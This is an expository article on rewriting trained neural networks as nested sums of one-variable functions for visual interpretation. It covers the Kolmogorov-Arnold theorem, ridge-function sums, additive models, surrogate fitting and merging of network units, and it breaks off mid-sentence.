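# Decomposing trained neural networks into nested additive components for visual interpretation

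## What does it mean to split a neural network into nested additive parts?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. People use it to predict a number, such as a patient's risk of a disease, from several inputs. A training algorithm adjusts the constants until the predictions fit a set of known cases. The trained network is a fixed function $f(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ that a computer can evaluate quickly but almost nobody can understand from its formula. Nested additive decomposition is one way to make such a function readable. The analyst rewrites $f$, exactly or approximately, as sums of one-variable functions, puts those sums inside further one-variable functions, and repeats this over one or more levels. These one-variable functions are the components, and each can be plotted as a curve. If there are only a few, a reader can inspect them all to see which inputs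 push the output up or down, where an effect bends, and which inputs change each other's effects.

### The network as nested sums

The usual network for tabular data (rows of cases, columns of inputs) is the feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron. It consists of layers of small units. A unit in the first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed one-variable function $\sigma$, the activation. A common choice is the logistic curve $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, which climbs in an S shape from 0 to 1. Units in the second hidden layer do the same thing to the outputs of the first layer, and the network's output is a weighted sum of whatever the second layer produces. With $d$ inputs, $M$ units in the first hidden layer and $K$ in the second, the whole function is

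$$f(x)=c+\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\,\sigma\Big(b_k+\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{km}\,\sigma\Big(a_m+\sum_{j=1}^{d}u_{mj}\,x_j\Big)\Big).$$

Now give each piece a name. Let $\phi_{mj}(x_j)=u_{mj}x_j$, let $\psi_{km}(t)=w_{km}\,\sigma(a_m+t)$, and let $\chi_k(s)=v_k\,\sigma(b_k+s)$. The same function becomes

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\chi_k\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M}\psi_{km}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_{mj}(x_j)\Big)\Big).$$

Only the notation has changed. Every $\phi$, $\psi$ and $\chi$ takes a single number, and only addition combines numbers, so a feedforward network is already in nested additive form. Horowitz and Mammen (2007), in *Rate-optimal estimation for a general class of nonparametric regression models*, studied the general version, with any number of levels and components of any smooth shape, and described it as a natural generalization of neural networks. In *The ET Interview* (2024), Horowitz remarked that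 still more general compositions, whose nesting is unknown in advance, have become important in the theory of neural networks.

This does not make the network readable. A modest network with 10 inputs and 100 units in each hidden layer has 1,000 components of type $\phi$, 10,000 of type $\psi$ and 100 of type $\chi$, which makes 11,100 curves to look at. The individual curves also show little. Each $\phi$ is a straight line, and each $\psi$ or $\chi$ is the same S shape, shifted and stretched, so plotting it adds nothing to the two constants that define it. If the trained function has a bump somewhere along $x_3$, the bump comes from many S shapes that partly cancel, and no single curve shows it.

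The wiring also makes the network hard to interpret. Every input enters every inner sum, so finding out what $x_3$ does means following 100 lines, each of which feeds 100 further curves. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, point out that a fully connected network, if complex enough, allows all possible interactions between inputs, and that the effect of any individual input often gets lost as a result. A useful decomposition therefore needs few components, and their shapes must carry the information.

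### Terms for describing the parts

An additive model has one component per input and adds them up:

$$f(x)=f_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\cdots+f_d(x_d).$$

This is the easiest case to read, since $d$ curves and a constant are the entire model. As Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) describe in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, if one plots the output against $x_1$ several times, holding the other inputs at different values each time, the curves all have the same shape and differ only in height.

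Two inputs interact when the effect of one changes with the value of the other. For a smooth function this means that the mixed second derivative is nonzero somewhere:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\neq 0.$$

In an additive model that derivative is zero everywhere, so an additive model cannot contain an interaction.

A projection is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a ridge function is a one-variable function applied to a projection:

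$$z=\beta_1x_1+\cdots+\beta_dx_d,\qquad r(x)=g(z).$$

With two inputs, the graph of a ridge function looks like a sheet of corrugated iron, whose height changes across the corrugations and stays constant along them. Each unit in a network's first hidden layer is a ridge function whose $g$ is the fixed activation. A ridge function can contain interactions even though it has only one curve, because it combines the inputs before applying the curve.

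Two more terms describe the shape of an effect. A function is monotone in $x_j$ if, with the other inputs held fixed, it never falls or never rises as $x_j$ grows. For a smooth function,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\ge 0\ \text{ everywhere,}\quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\le 0\ \text{ everywhere.}$$

Curvature is the change in the slope, which the second derivative measures:

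$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j^2}.$$

It is positive where the slope is increasing, negative where the slope is decreasing, and zero along a straight line.

### A worked example

Consider $f(x_1,x_2)=\exp(x_1^2-x_2)$. It has three components. Two of them sit inside, the parabola $x_1^2$ and the falling line $-x_2$, and their sum is $h=x_1^2-x_2$. The third is the outer curve $\exp(h)$. The inner sum is an additive model, and its mixed derivative is zero. The whole function is a different matter:

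$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}=-2x_1\exp(x_1^2-x_2),$$

which is nonzero everywhere except on the line $x_1=0$.

For example, when $x_2$ is 0, moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 1 to about 2.72, an increase of 1.72. When $x_2$ is 2, the same change raises the output from about 0.14 to about 0.37, an increase of only 0.23. In both cases $h$ rises by exactly 1, but the output rises more in the first because the exponential is steeper where $h$ is larger. More generally, if $F$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are smooth, the mixed derivative of $F[m_1(x_1)+m_2(x_2)]$ is $F''(h)\,m_1'(x_1)\,m_2'(x_2)$, so the inputs interact wherever $F$ curves and neither $m_1$ nor $m_2$ is flat.

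The outer curve also changes the curvature of each component's effect on the output. The component for $x_2$ is a straight line, but the output falls along a curve as $x_2$ grows, steeply at first and then more gently. The exponential preserves direction because it always increases. So $f$ is monotone in $x_2$, like the inner line, and in $x_1$ it falls until 0 and rises afterwards, like the parabola.

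Whether the inputs interact also depends on the scale used for the output. In both cases above, the move in $x_1$ multiplied the output by the same factor, about 2.72, so there is no interaction on a logarithmic scale, where $\log f=x_1^2-x_2$. A person who reads only the two inner curves would correctly read the effects on $\log f$ but misjudge those on $f$.

Three curves represent this function exactly. A network of S-shaped units can only approximate it, and only over a limited range of inputs, and would need several units to represent the parabola. Researchers who decompose networks hope that many trained networks have a short description of this kind. Universality theorems guarantee that some nested form exists for any continuous function, but not that it is short or smooth.

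### Exact rewriting, surrogate, or a readable network

People use the word "decomposition" for three different objects, and a plot of a component means something different for each.

An exact rewriting, like the formula with $\phi$, $\psi$ and $\chi$, is the trained network written in different notation. It gives the same output for every input, so anything correctly derived from it is true of the network. However, algebra alone does not reduce the number of parts.

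A surrogate is a second, more readable model that an analyst fits to the outputs of the trained network. In *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018) describe feeding inputs to the original model, recording its predictions, and training the readable model to reproduce those predictions instead of the original data. Their readable model, the xNN, is a sum of ridge functions. In *Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization*, Zhang and Apley (2023) single out one input at a time and compress all the inputs not yet shown into a single number $h$, the latent function. They then draw a level plot of the output against the chosen input and $h$.

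With a surrogate, everything hangs on fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the trained network on inputs that played no part in the fitting. The usual measure is the test r-squared,

$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(f(x^i)-\hat f(x^i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(f(x^i)-\bar f\big)^2},$$

where $\hat f$ is the surrogate and $\bar f$ is the average output of the trained network over the test inputs. A value of 1 means perfect agreement on the test inputs. The errors can also stack up. When the function of interest is a slow computer simulation, Zhang and Apley advise fitting a fast model to the simulation and then fitting the plottable network to the fast model, so the plots are two approximations away from the simulation.

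The remaining option is to skip the opaque network and train a readable one on the data. The components are then the model itself, so there is no other network they need to match. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* to model soil carbon and ecosystem respiration. They regard after-the-fact plots of an opaque model as approximations that can mislead. Part of their system nests one set of additive models inside another, which gives it the same form as a two-layer Kolmogorov-Arnold network, a network with adjustable curves in place of fixed activations. In one of their examples, the inner level computes a weighted difference of two inputs and the outer curve takes its absolute value, a relationship that a reader can identify in a few seconds.

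Vaughan and colleagues offer the xNN both as a model to train on data and as a surrogate for another model. Which use is appropriate depends on whether there is a particular network to explain. A bank that already uses a network to score loans has to explain that network, and a readable replacement with different predictions does not explain it. A soil scientist who wants to know how temperature affects carbon has no particular network to explain and may as well train a readable one.

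Plain additive models are easier to read than neural networks, and on average they seem to lose little accuracy. Doohan and colleagues collected 143 papers that compared the two on 430 datasets and found no consistent winner on the most common accuracy measures. Networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though that advantage narrowed over time. These averages over published comparisons are a poor guide to a dataset with a strong interaction, which an additive model can't represent unless somebody adds a term for it.

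### Early history

Statisticians used one-variable pieces before neural networks were popular because data in many dimensions are sparse. Suppose data are spread evenly over ten inputs, and we estimate the output at a point by averaging nearby cases. A box that covers 10 percent of each input's range holds, on average, one ten-billionth of the data. To hold 10 percent of the data, a box must cover about 80 percent of each range, so it includes cases far from the point. Smoothing along one variable at a time avoids this problem.

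Friedman and Stuetzle (1981), in *Projection Pursuit Regression*, used this argument to motivate a sum of ridge functions whose shapes come from the data. Their algorithm fits a smooth curve to the response along each projection it tries, and computes the share of the remaining variance that the curve explains. It searches for the projection with the highest share, subtracts that curve, and repeats the process on what remains. It stops when the next curve would explain too little.

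Their simplest test was the interaction $x_1x_2$, which defeats an additive model. From 200 noisy points the algorithm found two projections, very nearly $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ up to scale, each with a parabola, and it rejected a third. That is the identity

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

Friedman and Stuetzle also used their curves to explain data. In air pollution data from San Jose, the main projection was roughly temperature minus wind speed, both standardized. The amount of suspended particles hardly changed with this difference when it was low, but depended on it strongly and linearly when it was high. They admitted that the method struggles with surfaces that vary equally strongly along all projections.

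Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, went back to one component per input but put the sum inside a known outer function. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, their model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=s_0+s_1(x_1)+\cdots+s_d(x_d),$$

and for survival data the relative risk is $\exp[s_1(x_1)+\cdots+s_d(x_d)]$, the same shape as the worked example. The inputs add up on the logarithmic scale and interact on the scale of the risk itself.

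Soon after, Hwang, Li and colleagues linked projection pursuit to neural networks in *A Comparison of Projection Pursuit and Neural Network Regression Modeling*, writing both methods as the same one-hidden-layer formula. The network uses fixed S-shaped curves, while projection pursuit estimates its curves from the data. On five test functions of two inputs, projection pursuit with 3 or 5 units was about as accurate as networks with 5 or 10. The reduction in units is modest and the problems are small, but the result fits the idea that one flexible curve can replace several fixed ones.

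All of these methods fit curves to data, whereas Plate, Bert and colleagues (2000), in *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network*, started with a trained network and plotted the function it computes. Their method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works for any predictive model, including averages of many networks. It suits smooth functions with continuous inputs and few outputs. As Goldstein and colleagues describe it, the method samples points from the input space and draws the network's predictions in a scatterplot for each input. The plots show the effect of each input and where it is nonlinear, and they give some help in spotting interactions. The paper demonstrates the method on a network that predicts lung cancer risk from smoking and drinking.

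The same four researchers had already found that such a network may contain little complex structure. In *A comparison between neural networks and other statistical techniques*, Plate, Band and colleagues applied very small networks, with one hidden layer and at most four units, to 9,562 complete records of cancer patients in British Columbia. Over 28 cancer sites, their best group of networks reduced prediction error by 8.3 percent compared with a baseline that ignored the inputs. A stepwise logistic regression limited to age and years of cigarette smoking reduced it by 7.1 percent. To check that the networks had not missed complex relationships, the researchers made up outcomes with thresholds and interactions built in, and the networks predicted these markedly better than the simple models did. They concluded that the real data held few complex relationships, and suggested using networks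 to check that a simple model has not overlooked any.

To make that check, an analyst has to see the function, and the plots from 2000 allow this. Each plot shows predictions against a single input, but the plots don't split $f$ into components that can be combined to recover it.

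## Can every function be written this way, and with how many parts?

Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that any continuous function of several inputs can be built exactly from a small number of one-variable functions and addition. However, the pieces in his construction are too jagged for plots of them to be useful. Sums of ridge functions have much smoother pieces, but they usually only approximate the target, and the number of pieces can grow very fast with the number of inputs. Zhang and Apley state a similar guarantee for the form behind their level plots, but only a weaker version is true.

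### The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem

The theorem answered an old question from algebra. David Hilbert had conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables are impossible to build from functions of two. Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, recounts how Vladimir Arnold refuted this and how Kolmogorov then went further, to functions of one variable. In its usual form, the theorem is about a continuous function $f$ of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. For every such $f$ there are continuous one-variable functions $g_q$ and $\psi_{pq}$ with

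$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\sum_{q=0}^{2d} g_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{d}\psi_{pq}(x_p)\Big).$$

This is a nested additive form with $2d+1$ outer functions and $d(2d+1)$ inner ones, for a total of $(2d+1)(d+1)$ components. For 10 inputs, that is 231 components, compared with 11,100 for the modest network in the previous section. The inner functions don't depend on $f$, so the same 210 work for every continuous function of 10 inputs, and only the 21 outer functions have to change. Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited*, quotes a later version that needs only one inner function and one outer function, which the formula shifts and rescales to make all the others.

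The inner curves are the same for every $f$, so plotting them reveals nothing about a particular function. They encode several inputs as one number. A simple construction by Schmidt-Hieber interleaves the decimal digits of two inputs, so that $x_1=0.37$ and $x_2=0.52$ give 0.3572. Taking alternate digits recovers both inputs, so an outer function can map this number to the right value of $f$. The number is also a sum of one-variable functions, because 0.37 becomes 0.3070, 0.52 becomes 0.0502, and these add to 0.3572. So every function of two inputs, continuous or not, can be written as $g[\psi_1(x_1)+\psi_2(x_2)]$, with only three components.

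However, $\psi_1$ is discontinuous. As $x_1$ rises through 0.2999… to 0.3, $\psi_1$ jumps from about 0.209 to 0.3. It jumps by the same amount at each of the other one-digit decimals, and by less at every longer decimal that terminates. The outer function is no easier to read. With 10 inputs, the second digit of $x_1$ is in the eleventh decimal place of the sum, so a reader would have to tell apart points on the horizontal axis that differ by one part in a hundred billion.

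Kolmogorov's components are continuous, which rules out a single sum of this kind, since no continuous function can give every point of a square its own number. Kurkova explains how Kolmogorov used several sums instead. If each inner function is a staircase, with flat steps joined by short, steep slopes, the sum of the staircases is constant on small boxes where every input lies on a flat step. With the right step heights, each box gets its own number, and the outer function can turn that number into the value of $f$ at some point in the box. This fails in the gaps between boxes, where at least one input is on a slope. Kolmogorov therefore used $2d+1$ sets of staircases and shifted their slopes, so that each input value lies on a slope in at most one set. Since a point has $d$ coordinates, it lies in a gap for at most $d$ of the sets and in a box for at least $d+1$.

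One round of this gives an approximation. For exact equality, the construction has to keep replacing every step with smaller steps forever. In the limit, each inner function is continuous and always rising, but its graph is a fractal, with more steps at every magnification. Schmidt-Hieber notes that the outer functions can also vary wildly, even when $f$ is smooth. Requiring smooth components doesn't fix this, because the theorem then fails.

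### The dispute over whether it matters

In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that the theorem could help people understand multilayer networks, since its formula resembles a network with two hidden layers. Girosi and Poggio disagreed in *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant* (1989). Kurkova lists their two main objections. The first is that the inner functions are far too rough to resemble anything in a real network. The second is that the outer functions depend on $f$ in a way that no fixed formula with adjustable constants can cover, and training a network only adjusts the constants in such a formula.

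Kurkova replied that both problems disappear if an approximation is enough. Rough functions are mostly limits of smooth ones, so one can stop the construction after finitely many stages. A staircase with finitely many steps is then easy to approximate with S-shaped curves, one for each step. Each inner or outer component becomes a small network with a finite list of constants. Together they form a network with two hidden layers that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

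She also estimated its size. For $d$ inputs, the hidden layers need about $dm(m+1)$ and $m^2(m+1)^d$ units, where $m$ depends on the required accuracy and on how quickly $f$ changes. With 5 inputs and $m=20$, that is 2,100 units in one layer and about 1.6 billion in the other. Schmidt-Hieber calculates that the construction uses more than $m^{d+4}$ constants, although standard methods reach the same order of error with about $m^d$.

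Cybenko (1989) and others had already shown that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, so Kurkova's conclusion was not new. Cybenko thought that demanding an exact finite formula was "asking for too much". Kurkova acknowledged these results but argued that her approach shows how to construct the approximating network, while the proofs from functional analysis are elegant but indirect. Kolmogorov's original proof was not constructive either. According to Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, several mathematicians corrected it before Braun and Griebel gave a complete constructive proof.

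Kurkova was right that networks can imitate Kolmogorov's construction, but the objection about roughness still holds for someone who wants to interpret the components. A finite staircase function with rounded corners is technically smooth, but its steps only sort the inputs into boxes, and only the fineness of the steps depends on $f$. Schmidt-Hieber's improved version moves the difficulty to the inner function. The outer function is continuous if $f$ is, but the inner function is discontinuous, and a deep network that copies the formula uses most of its layers to approximate it.

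### Sums of ridge functions

The smoothest possible inner functions are straight lines. If every $\psi_{pq}$ is a straight line, each inner sum is a projection and the whole formula is a sum of ridge functions. The simplest interaction, a product of two inputs, shows how such a sum can work. For any nonzero $a$ and $b$,

$$(ax+by)^2=a^2x^2+2abxy+b^2y^2,$$
$$(ax-by)^2=a^2x^2-2abxy+b^2y^2.$$

Subtracting one line from the other cancels the squares and leaves $4abxy$, so

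$$xy=c\,(ax+by)^2-c\,(ax-by)^2,\qquad c=\frac{1}{4ab}.$$

Two parabolas therefore represent the product exactly. Friedman and Stuetzle's algorithm found the version with $a=b$, but any other nonzero pair also works, so the product alone does not determine the projections.

Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, extend this to all polynomials. They build $x^py^q$ from the powers $(x+c_iy)^{p+q}$ for $p+q+1$ different constants $c_i$. Expanding each power gives a mixture of the same $p+q+1$ terms, from $x^{p+q}$ and $x^{p+q-1}y$ down to $y^{p+q}$. There are as many powers as terms and the constants all differ, so the linear equations for the weights can be solved to give a weighted sum that keeps $x^py^q$ and cancels every other term. Adding further inputs one at a time, they show that $(P+1)^{N-1}$ projections are enough for any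 polynomial of degree $P$ in $N$ inputs.

That bound can be very loose. For quadratic polynomials in 9 inputs it gives $3^8=6{,}561$ projections, but 9 are enough. This follows from a standard result in linear algebra: any such polynomial can be written as a sum of one-variable quadratics along 9 perpendicular directions.

A polynomial can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, so the result for polynomials extends approximately to all continuous functions. Phan and colleagues write the polynomial as a sum of ridge functions, then approximate each ridge function's curve with a small one-input network. They call this a projected neural additive model. The xNN of Vaughan and colleagues has the same form, so it can also approximate any continuous function, which a plain additive model cannot do.

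Phan and colleagues also derive how fast the error falls. If $f$ has $s$ continuous derivatives, a polynomial of degree $P$ can approximate it with an error of order $P^{-s}$. The number of projections $M$ grows like $P^{N-1}$, so $P$ grows like $M^{1/(N-1)}$. Putting these together gives

$$\text{largest error}\le C\,M^{-s/(N-1)},$$

where $C$ depends on the region, on $s$ and $N$, and on the size of $f$ and its derivatives.

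With 9 inputs and 2 derivatives, the exponent is $-2/8=-1/4$, so halving the bound requires $2^4=16$ times as many projections. A model with 10 projections would need 160, and halving the bound again would take 2,560. In general, $M$ must grow by a factor of $2^{(N-1)/s}$. With 2 derivatives, this factor rises from 2 for 3 inputs to 256 for 17. Smoother functions need a smaller increase. With 9 inputs and 8 derivatives, doubling the number of projections is enough.

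Choosing better projections would not improve the exponent, which is the best possible for sums of ridge functions according to a result by Maiorov that Phan and colleagues cite. This limit applies to the hardest functions with a given number of derivatives, and a particular function may need far fewer pieces. For example, an additive model with 9 inputs needs at most 9 projections, and $(x_1+\cdots+x_9)^2$ needs one.

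On real data, a few projections can be enough. Phan and colleagues tested their models on 243,746 mathematical knots, using 17 measured properties of each knot to predict which of 14 values another property takes. An additive model got 92.4 percent right. A model with 8 projections got 93.6 percent, one with 17 got 95.0, and one with 64 got 95.9, about the same as an ordinary network at 95.8. Most of the accuracy was available without any interactions, which nobody could have learned from the error bound. The more accurate models are somewhat harder to read, though. Phan and colleagues point out that a curve drawn against a projection does not directly show what any single input contributes.

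Some simple functions, such as $\exp(x_1x_2)$, cannot be written exactly as a finite sum of smooth ridge functions. Each ridge function is constant along some direction, so its derivative in that direction is zero. Differentiating the sum once along each of these directions therefore gives zero. The same derivatives turn $\exp(x_1x_2)$ into itself times a nonzero polynomial, so the sum cannot equal $\exp(x_1x_2)$.

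One more level of nesting solves the problem:

$$\exp(x_1x_2)=\exp\Big[\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2\Big],$$

which has only three curves. Nesting also helps with long products. One of the constructions in the paper by Phan and colleagues uses $2^{d-1}$ projections for a product of $d$ inputs, which makes 512 for a product of 10. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the alternative $xy=\exp(\log x+\log y)$. If all the inputs are positive, the same trick writes a product of 10 with 11 curves, namely 10 logarithms and an exponential.

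### One input and a summary of the rest

Zhang and Apley's level plots use an outer function of two variables, the chosen input $x_j$ and the latent function $h$ of all the others, $x_{\setminus j}$. Their Theorem 2.1 covers every continuous $f$ on $[0,1]^d$, every choice of $j$ and every $\epsilon>0$. It states that there are continuous functions $g$ and $h$ such that

$$\big|f(x)-g\big(x_j,\,h(x_{\setminus j})\big)\big|<\epsilon\quad\text{for all }x\in[0,1]^d.$$

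With two inputs this is obviously true, because $h$ can simply be the other input. With three it is false. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1x_2+(1-x_1)x_3,$$

which is a weighted average of $x_2$ and $x_3$, with $x_1$ setting the weights. Single out $x_1$. When $x_1=1$ the output is $x_2$, and when $x_1=0$ it is $x_3$. So the single number $h(x_2,x_3)$ would have to determine both $x_2$ and $x_3$, at least approximately, and a continuous $h$ cannot do this.

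To prove it, let $h$ be any continuous function on the square of possible values of $x_2$ and $x_3$. For each point $p$ on the edge of the square, let $p^*$ be the point opposite it through the center. As $p$ moves along the edge from any starting point to the opposite one, the difference $h(p)-h(p^*)$ varies continuously and ends at the negative of its starting value. The difference must therefore be zero somewhere along the way, and there $h$ has the same value at two opposite edge points.

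Opposite edge points always differ by exactly 1 in at least one coordinate. If they differ by 1 in $x_2$, the true outputs at $x_1=1$ also differ by 1. But $g(1,h)$ has the same value at both points, so it is wrong by at least 1/2 at one of them. If they differ by 1 in $x_3$, the same argument applies at $x_1=0$. This holds for every continuous $h$ and any $g$, even a discontinuous one.

An error of 1/2 is the worst possible here, because $f$ always lies between 0 and 1 and a model that predicts 1/2 everywhere is never off by more than 1/2. Zhang and Apley's proof is in an online supplement, but one counterexample is enough to refute the theorem as they state it. The theorem also fails for more than three inputs, since one can add inputs that $f$ ignores.

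Zhang and Apley warn that for some choices of $x_j$ the latent function may be too complex to estimate, and they recommend finding an input for which it is well behaved, but changing the input does not make the theorem hold here. If $x_2$ is singled out instead, the same pair of opposite points, now in the square of $x_1$ and $x_3$, gives outputs that differ by at least 1/2 either at $x_2=0$ or at $x_2=1$, so the error is at least 1/4 somewhere. By symmetry the same is true for $x_3$, so no choice of input gives an arbitrarily small error everywhere.

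### What survives if only the average error matters

A weaker version of the theorem is true, in that suitable continuous functions $g$ and $h$ always exist if we only require a small mean squared error. For the example above, we can cut off the earlier digit interleaving after one digit per input. We divide the square of $x_2$ and $x_3$ into a 10-by-10 grid of cells with thin strips between them. We set $h$ to 0.00 on the first cell, 0.01 on the next, and so on up to 0.99, with continuous changes in the strips. For each of these codes, we set $g$ to the value of $f$ at the center of the corresponding cell, and we interpolate between codes.

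The approximation is good inside a cell, because $f$ hardly changes there. It can be very bad in the strips, and by the argument above it must be off by at least 1/2 somewhere. But we can make the strips as thin as we like. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the strips cover 0.05 percent of the square, the r-squared is at least 0.98. More cells and thinner strips bring the r-squared as close to 1 as we want. The construction works for any continuous function, and we can repeat it on $h$ to add more levels.

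Zhang and Apley fit $g$ and $h$ together as a neural network and judge the fit by its r-squared on random test points, which depends on mean squared error. So the failure of their theorem does not invalidate the fits they report. But without the theorem, a fit with a high r-squared can still have large errors in a small region, and a random test sample may contain no points from that region.

The weaker version does not guarantee anything readable either. In the grid example, the codes 0.09 and 0.10 are neighbors on the axis for $h$, but they stand for cells at opposite ends of the range of $x_3$. A plot of the output against $x_1$ and $h$ would be a row of 100 strips in a nearly meaningless order.

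A simple latent function gives a much cleaner plot, but here that plot would be misleading. With $h=x_2+x_3$, the best possible $g$ is $h/2$, and the r-squared is 0.75. The plot is a tilted plane that is flat along $x_1$, so a reader would conclude that $x_1$ has no effect. In fact, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 changes the output by $x_2-x_3$, which can be anything from $-1$ to 1.

### Finding few and smooth parts

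An existence theorem doesn't establish how many parts a particular function needs, whether those parts will be smooth enough to read, or whether training will find them. Halverson notes that the universal approximation theorem for ordinary networks likewise gives neither the number of units required nor a way to find good values for their constants. Phan and colleagues describe their results as "only existential" for the same reason.

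Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, give an example in which the number of levels makes the difference. They fitted Kolmogorov-Arnold networks to 3,000 points from

$$f=\exp\Big[\tfrac12\big(\sin(\pi(x_1^2+x_2^2))+\sin(\pi(x_3^2+x_4^2))\big)\Big].$$

With three levels, this function needs only seven curves: four parabolas, two sine curves and an exponential. The researchers' three-level network learned smooth curves. They also tried a two-level network with 9 units in the middle, the $2d+1$ for which Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees an exact form. But the network's adjustable curves are smooth, and training made some of them oscillate rapidly. The two-level network was also less accurate, and it began to overfit when the researchers allowed its curves finer detail.

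Liu and colleagues argue that such cases are common, since many functions in science are smooth and combine only a few quantities at a time. They also prove an error bound for their networks that improves at a rate independent of the number of inputs. If each curve is a spline, made of polynomial pieces of degree $k$ on a grid of $G$ intervals, the error is at most a constant times $G^{-(k+1)}$. With cubic pieces, doubling $G$ divides the bound by 16 while the number of curves stays the same.

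This rate looks far better than the one for ridge sums, but the two results start from different assumptions. Phan and colleagues assume only that $f$ is smooth. Liu and colleagues assume that $f$ already has a nested form with smooth components, and the constant in their bound depends on that form. They call this a strong assumption and caution against expecting the rate in every application. An analyst with a trained network usually doesn't know whether a short, smooth form exists or how many levels it would have, so in practice the analyst can fit one and check how closely it matches the network.

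## How are readable parts obtained from a trained network?

Algebra can sometimes simplify a trained network without changing its output, but rarely enough to help a reader. Analysts therefore usually fit a surrogate model designed to have few parts. Two such designs are the explainable neural network and the Kolmogorov-Arnold network, although both were originally tested by fitting them directly to data, not to a trained network.

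### Merging units

Each unit in the first hidden layer applies the activation to its own projection. If several units have weight vectors that point the same way, or exactly opposite ways, their projections are all multiples of a single projection $z$. Suppose the network has one hidden layer, and unit $m$ receives $s_m z+a_m$ and has outgoing weight $v_m$. Together, these units add

$$g(z)=\sum_m v_m\,\sigma(s_m z+a_m)$$

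to the output. This depends only on $z$, so it is one ridge function, and one curve replaces all the units.

For example, take the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, which is 0 when $u$ is negative and $u$ otherwise, and two units that together contribute

$$g(z)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z-0.5).$$

Between 0 and 0.5 only the first term is active, so $g=2z$. Above 0.5 both terms are active, so $g=2z-4(z-0.5)=2-2z$. On $[0,1]$ the curve rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at $z=0.5$, then falls back to 0. If $z$ is the average of two inputs between 0 and 1, a reader can see from this curve, but not from separate plots of the two units, that the output is highest when the average is 0.5.

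*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) lists the cases in which units are redundant in networks with the S-shaped activation tanh. A unit with zero outgoing weight contributes nothing, and a unit with zero incoming weights contributes only a constant. Two units with the same incoming weights and bias can be merged into one, and so can two units whose incoming weights and biases are negatives of each other, because $\tanh(-u)=-\tanh(u)$.

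These coincidences are rare in real networks. Training starts from random weights and adjusts each unit's weights separately, so with two or more inputs, two weight vectors almost never end up exactly parallel. Deeper layers have the same problem. A unit in the second hidden layer receives a sum of curves instead of a projection, and two such units share that sum only if their incoming weights are parallel.

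ReLU networks can also be made smaller without changing their output, by removing or merging units that are always on or always off. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+3)$ is always on and equals $x_1+x_2+3$. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) finds all such units by solving a single optimization problem. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the smaller network only has to agree with the original on inputs that can occur. In a network with one hidden layer, all the always-on units add up to one linear function, even if their weight vectors point in different directions. The units that switch between on and off remain, and these are harder to read than the linear part.

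Units that are only nearly parallel can be merged approximately. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) proves that if all the ReLU units in a one-layer network are close to a single unit, two units facing opposite ways can approximate the whole network. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, and the bound on the squared error grows with the square of the number of units merged. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges two units if, on sample inputs, their outputs rise and fall almost in proportion and they are on for almost the same inputs.

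Most of this work aims for a smaller network, which restricts the merged unit to the same type as the units it replaces. According to *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026), an earlier merging method relies on algebraic properties of ReLU and does not directly apply to S-shaped units. An analyst who only wants to plot $g$ can let the merged curve take any shape. But if the merging is approximate, the result is a surrogate, and the analyst has to check its fidelity to the original network.

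### Fitting a surrogate

A surrogate can be fitted whatever the network's weights are. The analyst first chooses the inputs, which can be training rows without their outcomes, new rows, or artificial points. Vaughan and colleagues compare this with experiments on computer simulations, where researchers can design the inputs to answer particular questions, whereas analysts of machine learning models often have only observational data. The choice of inputs affects the surrogate's curves. For example, if the network computes $x_1x_2$, the surrogate is additive, and the two inputs are independent and spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the best surrogate is zero everywhere. If the inputs are instead equal in every row, the surrogate $x_1^2$ fits those rows perfectly but is unreliable elsewhere.

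Next, the analyst runs the network on every chosen input and records the output. For a yes-or-no prediction, analysts commonly record the log-odds, the scale that Hastie and Tibshirani used, instead of the probability. This step requires no access to the network's weights. The recorded outputs contain no random noise, and the analyst can collect as many as computing time allows.

The analyst then fits the surrogate $\hat f$ to the outputs by minimizing

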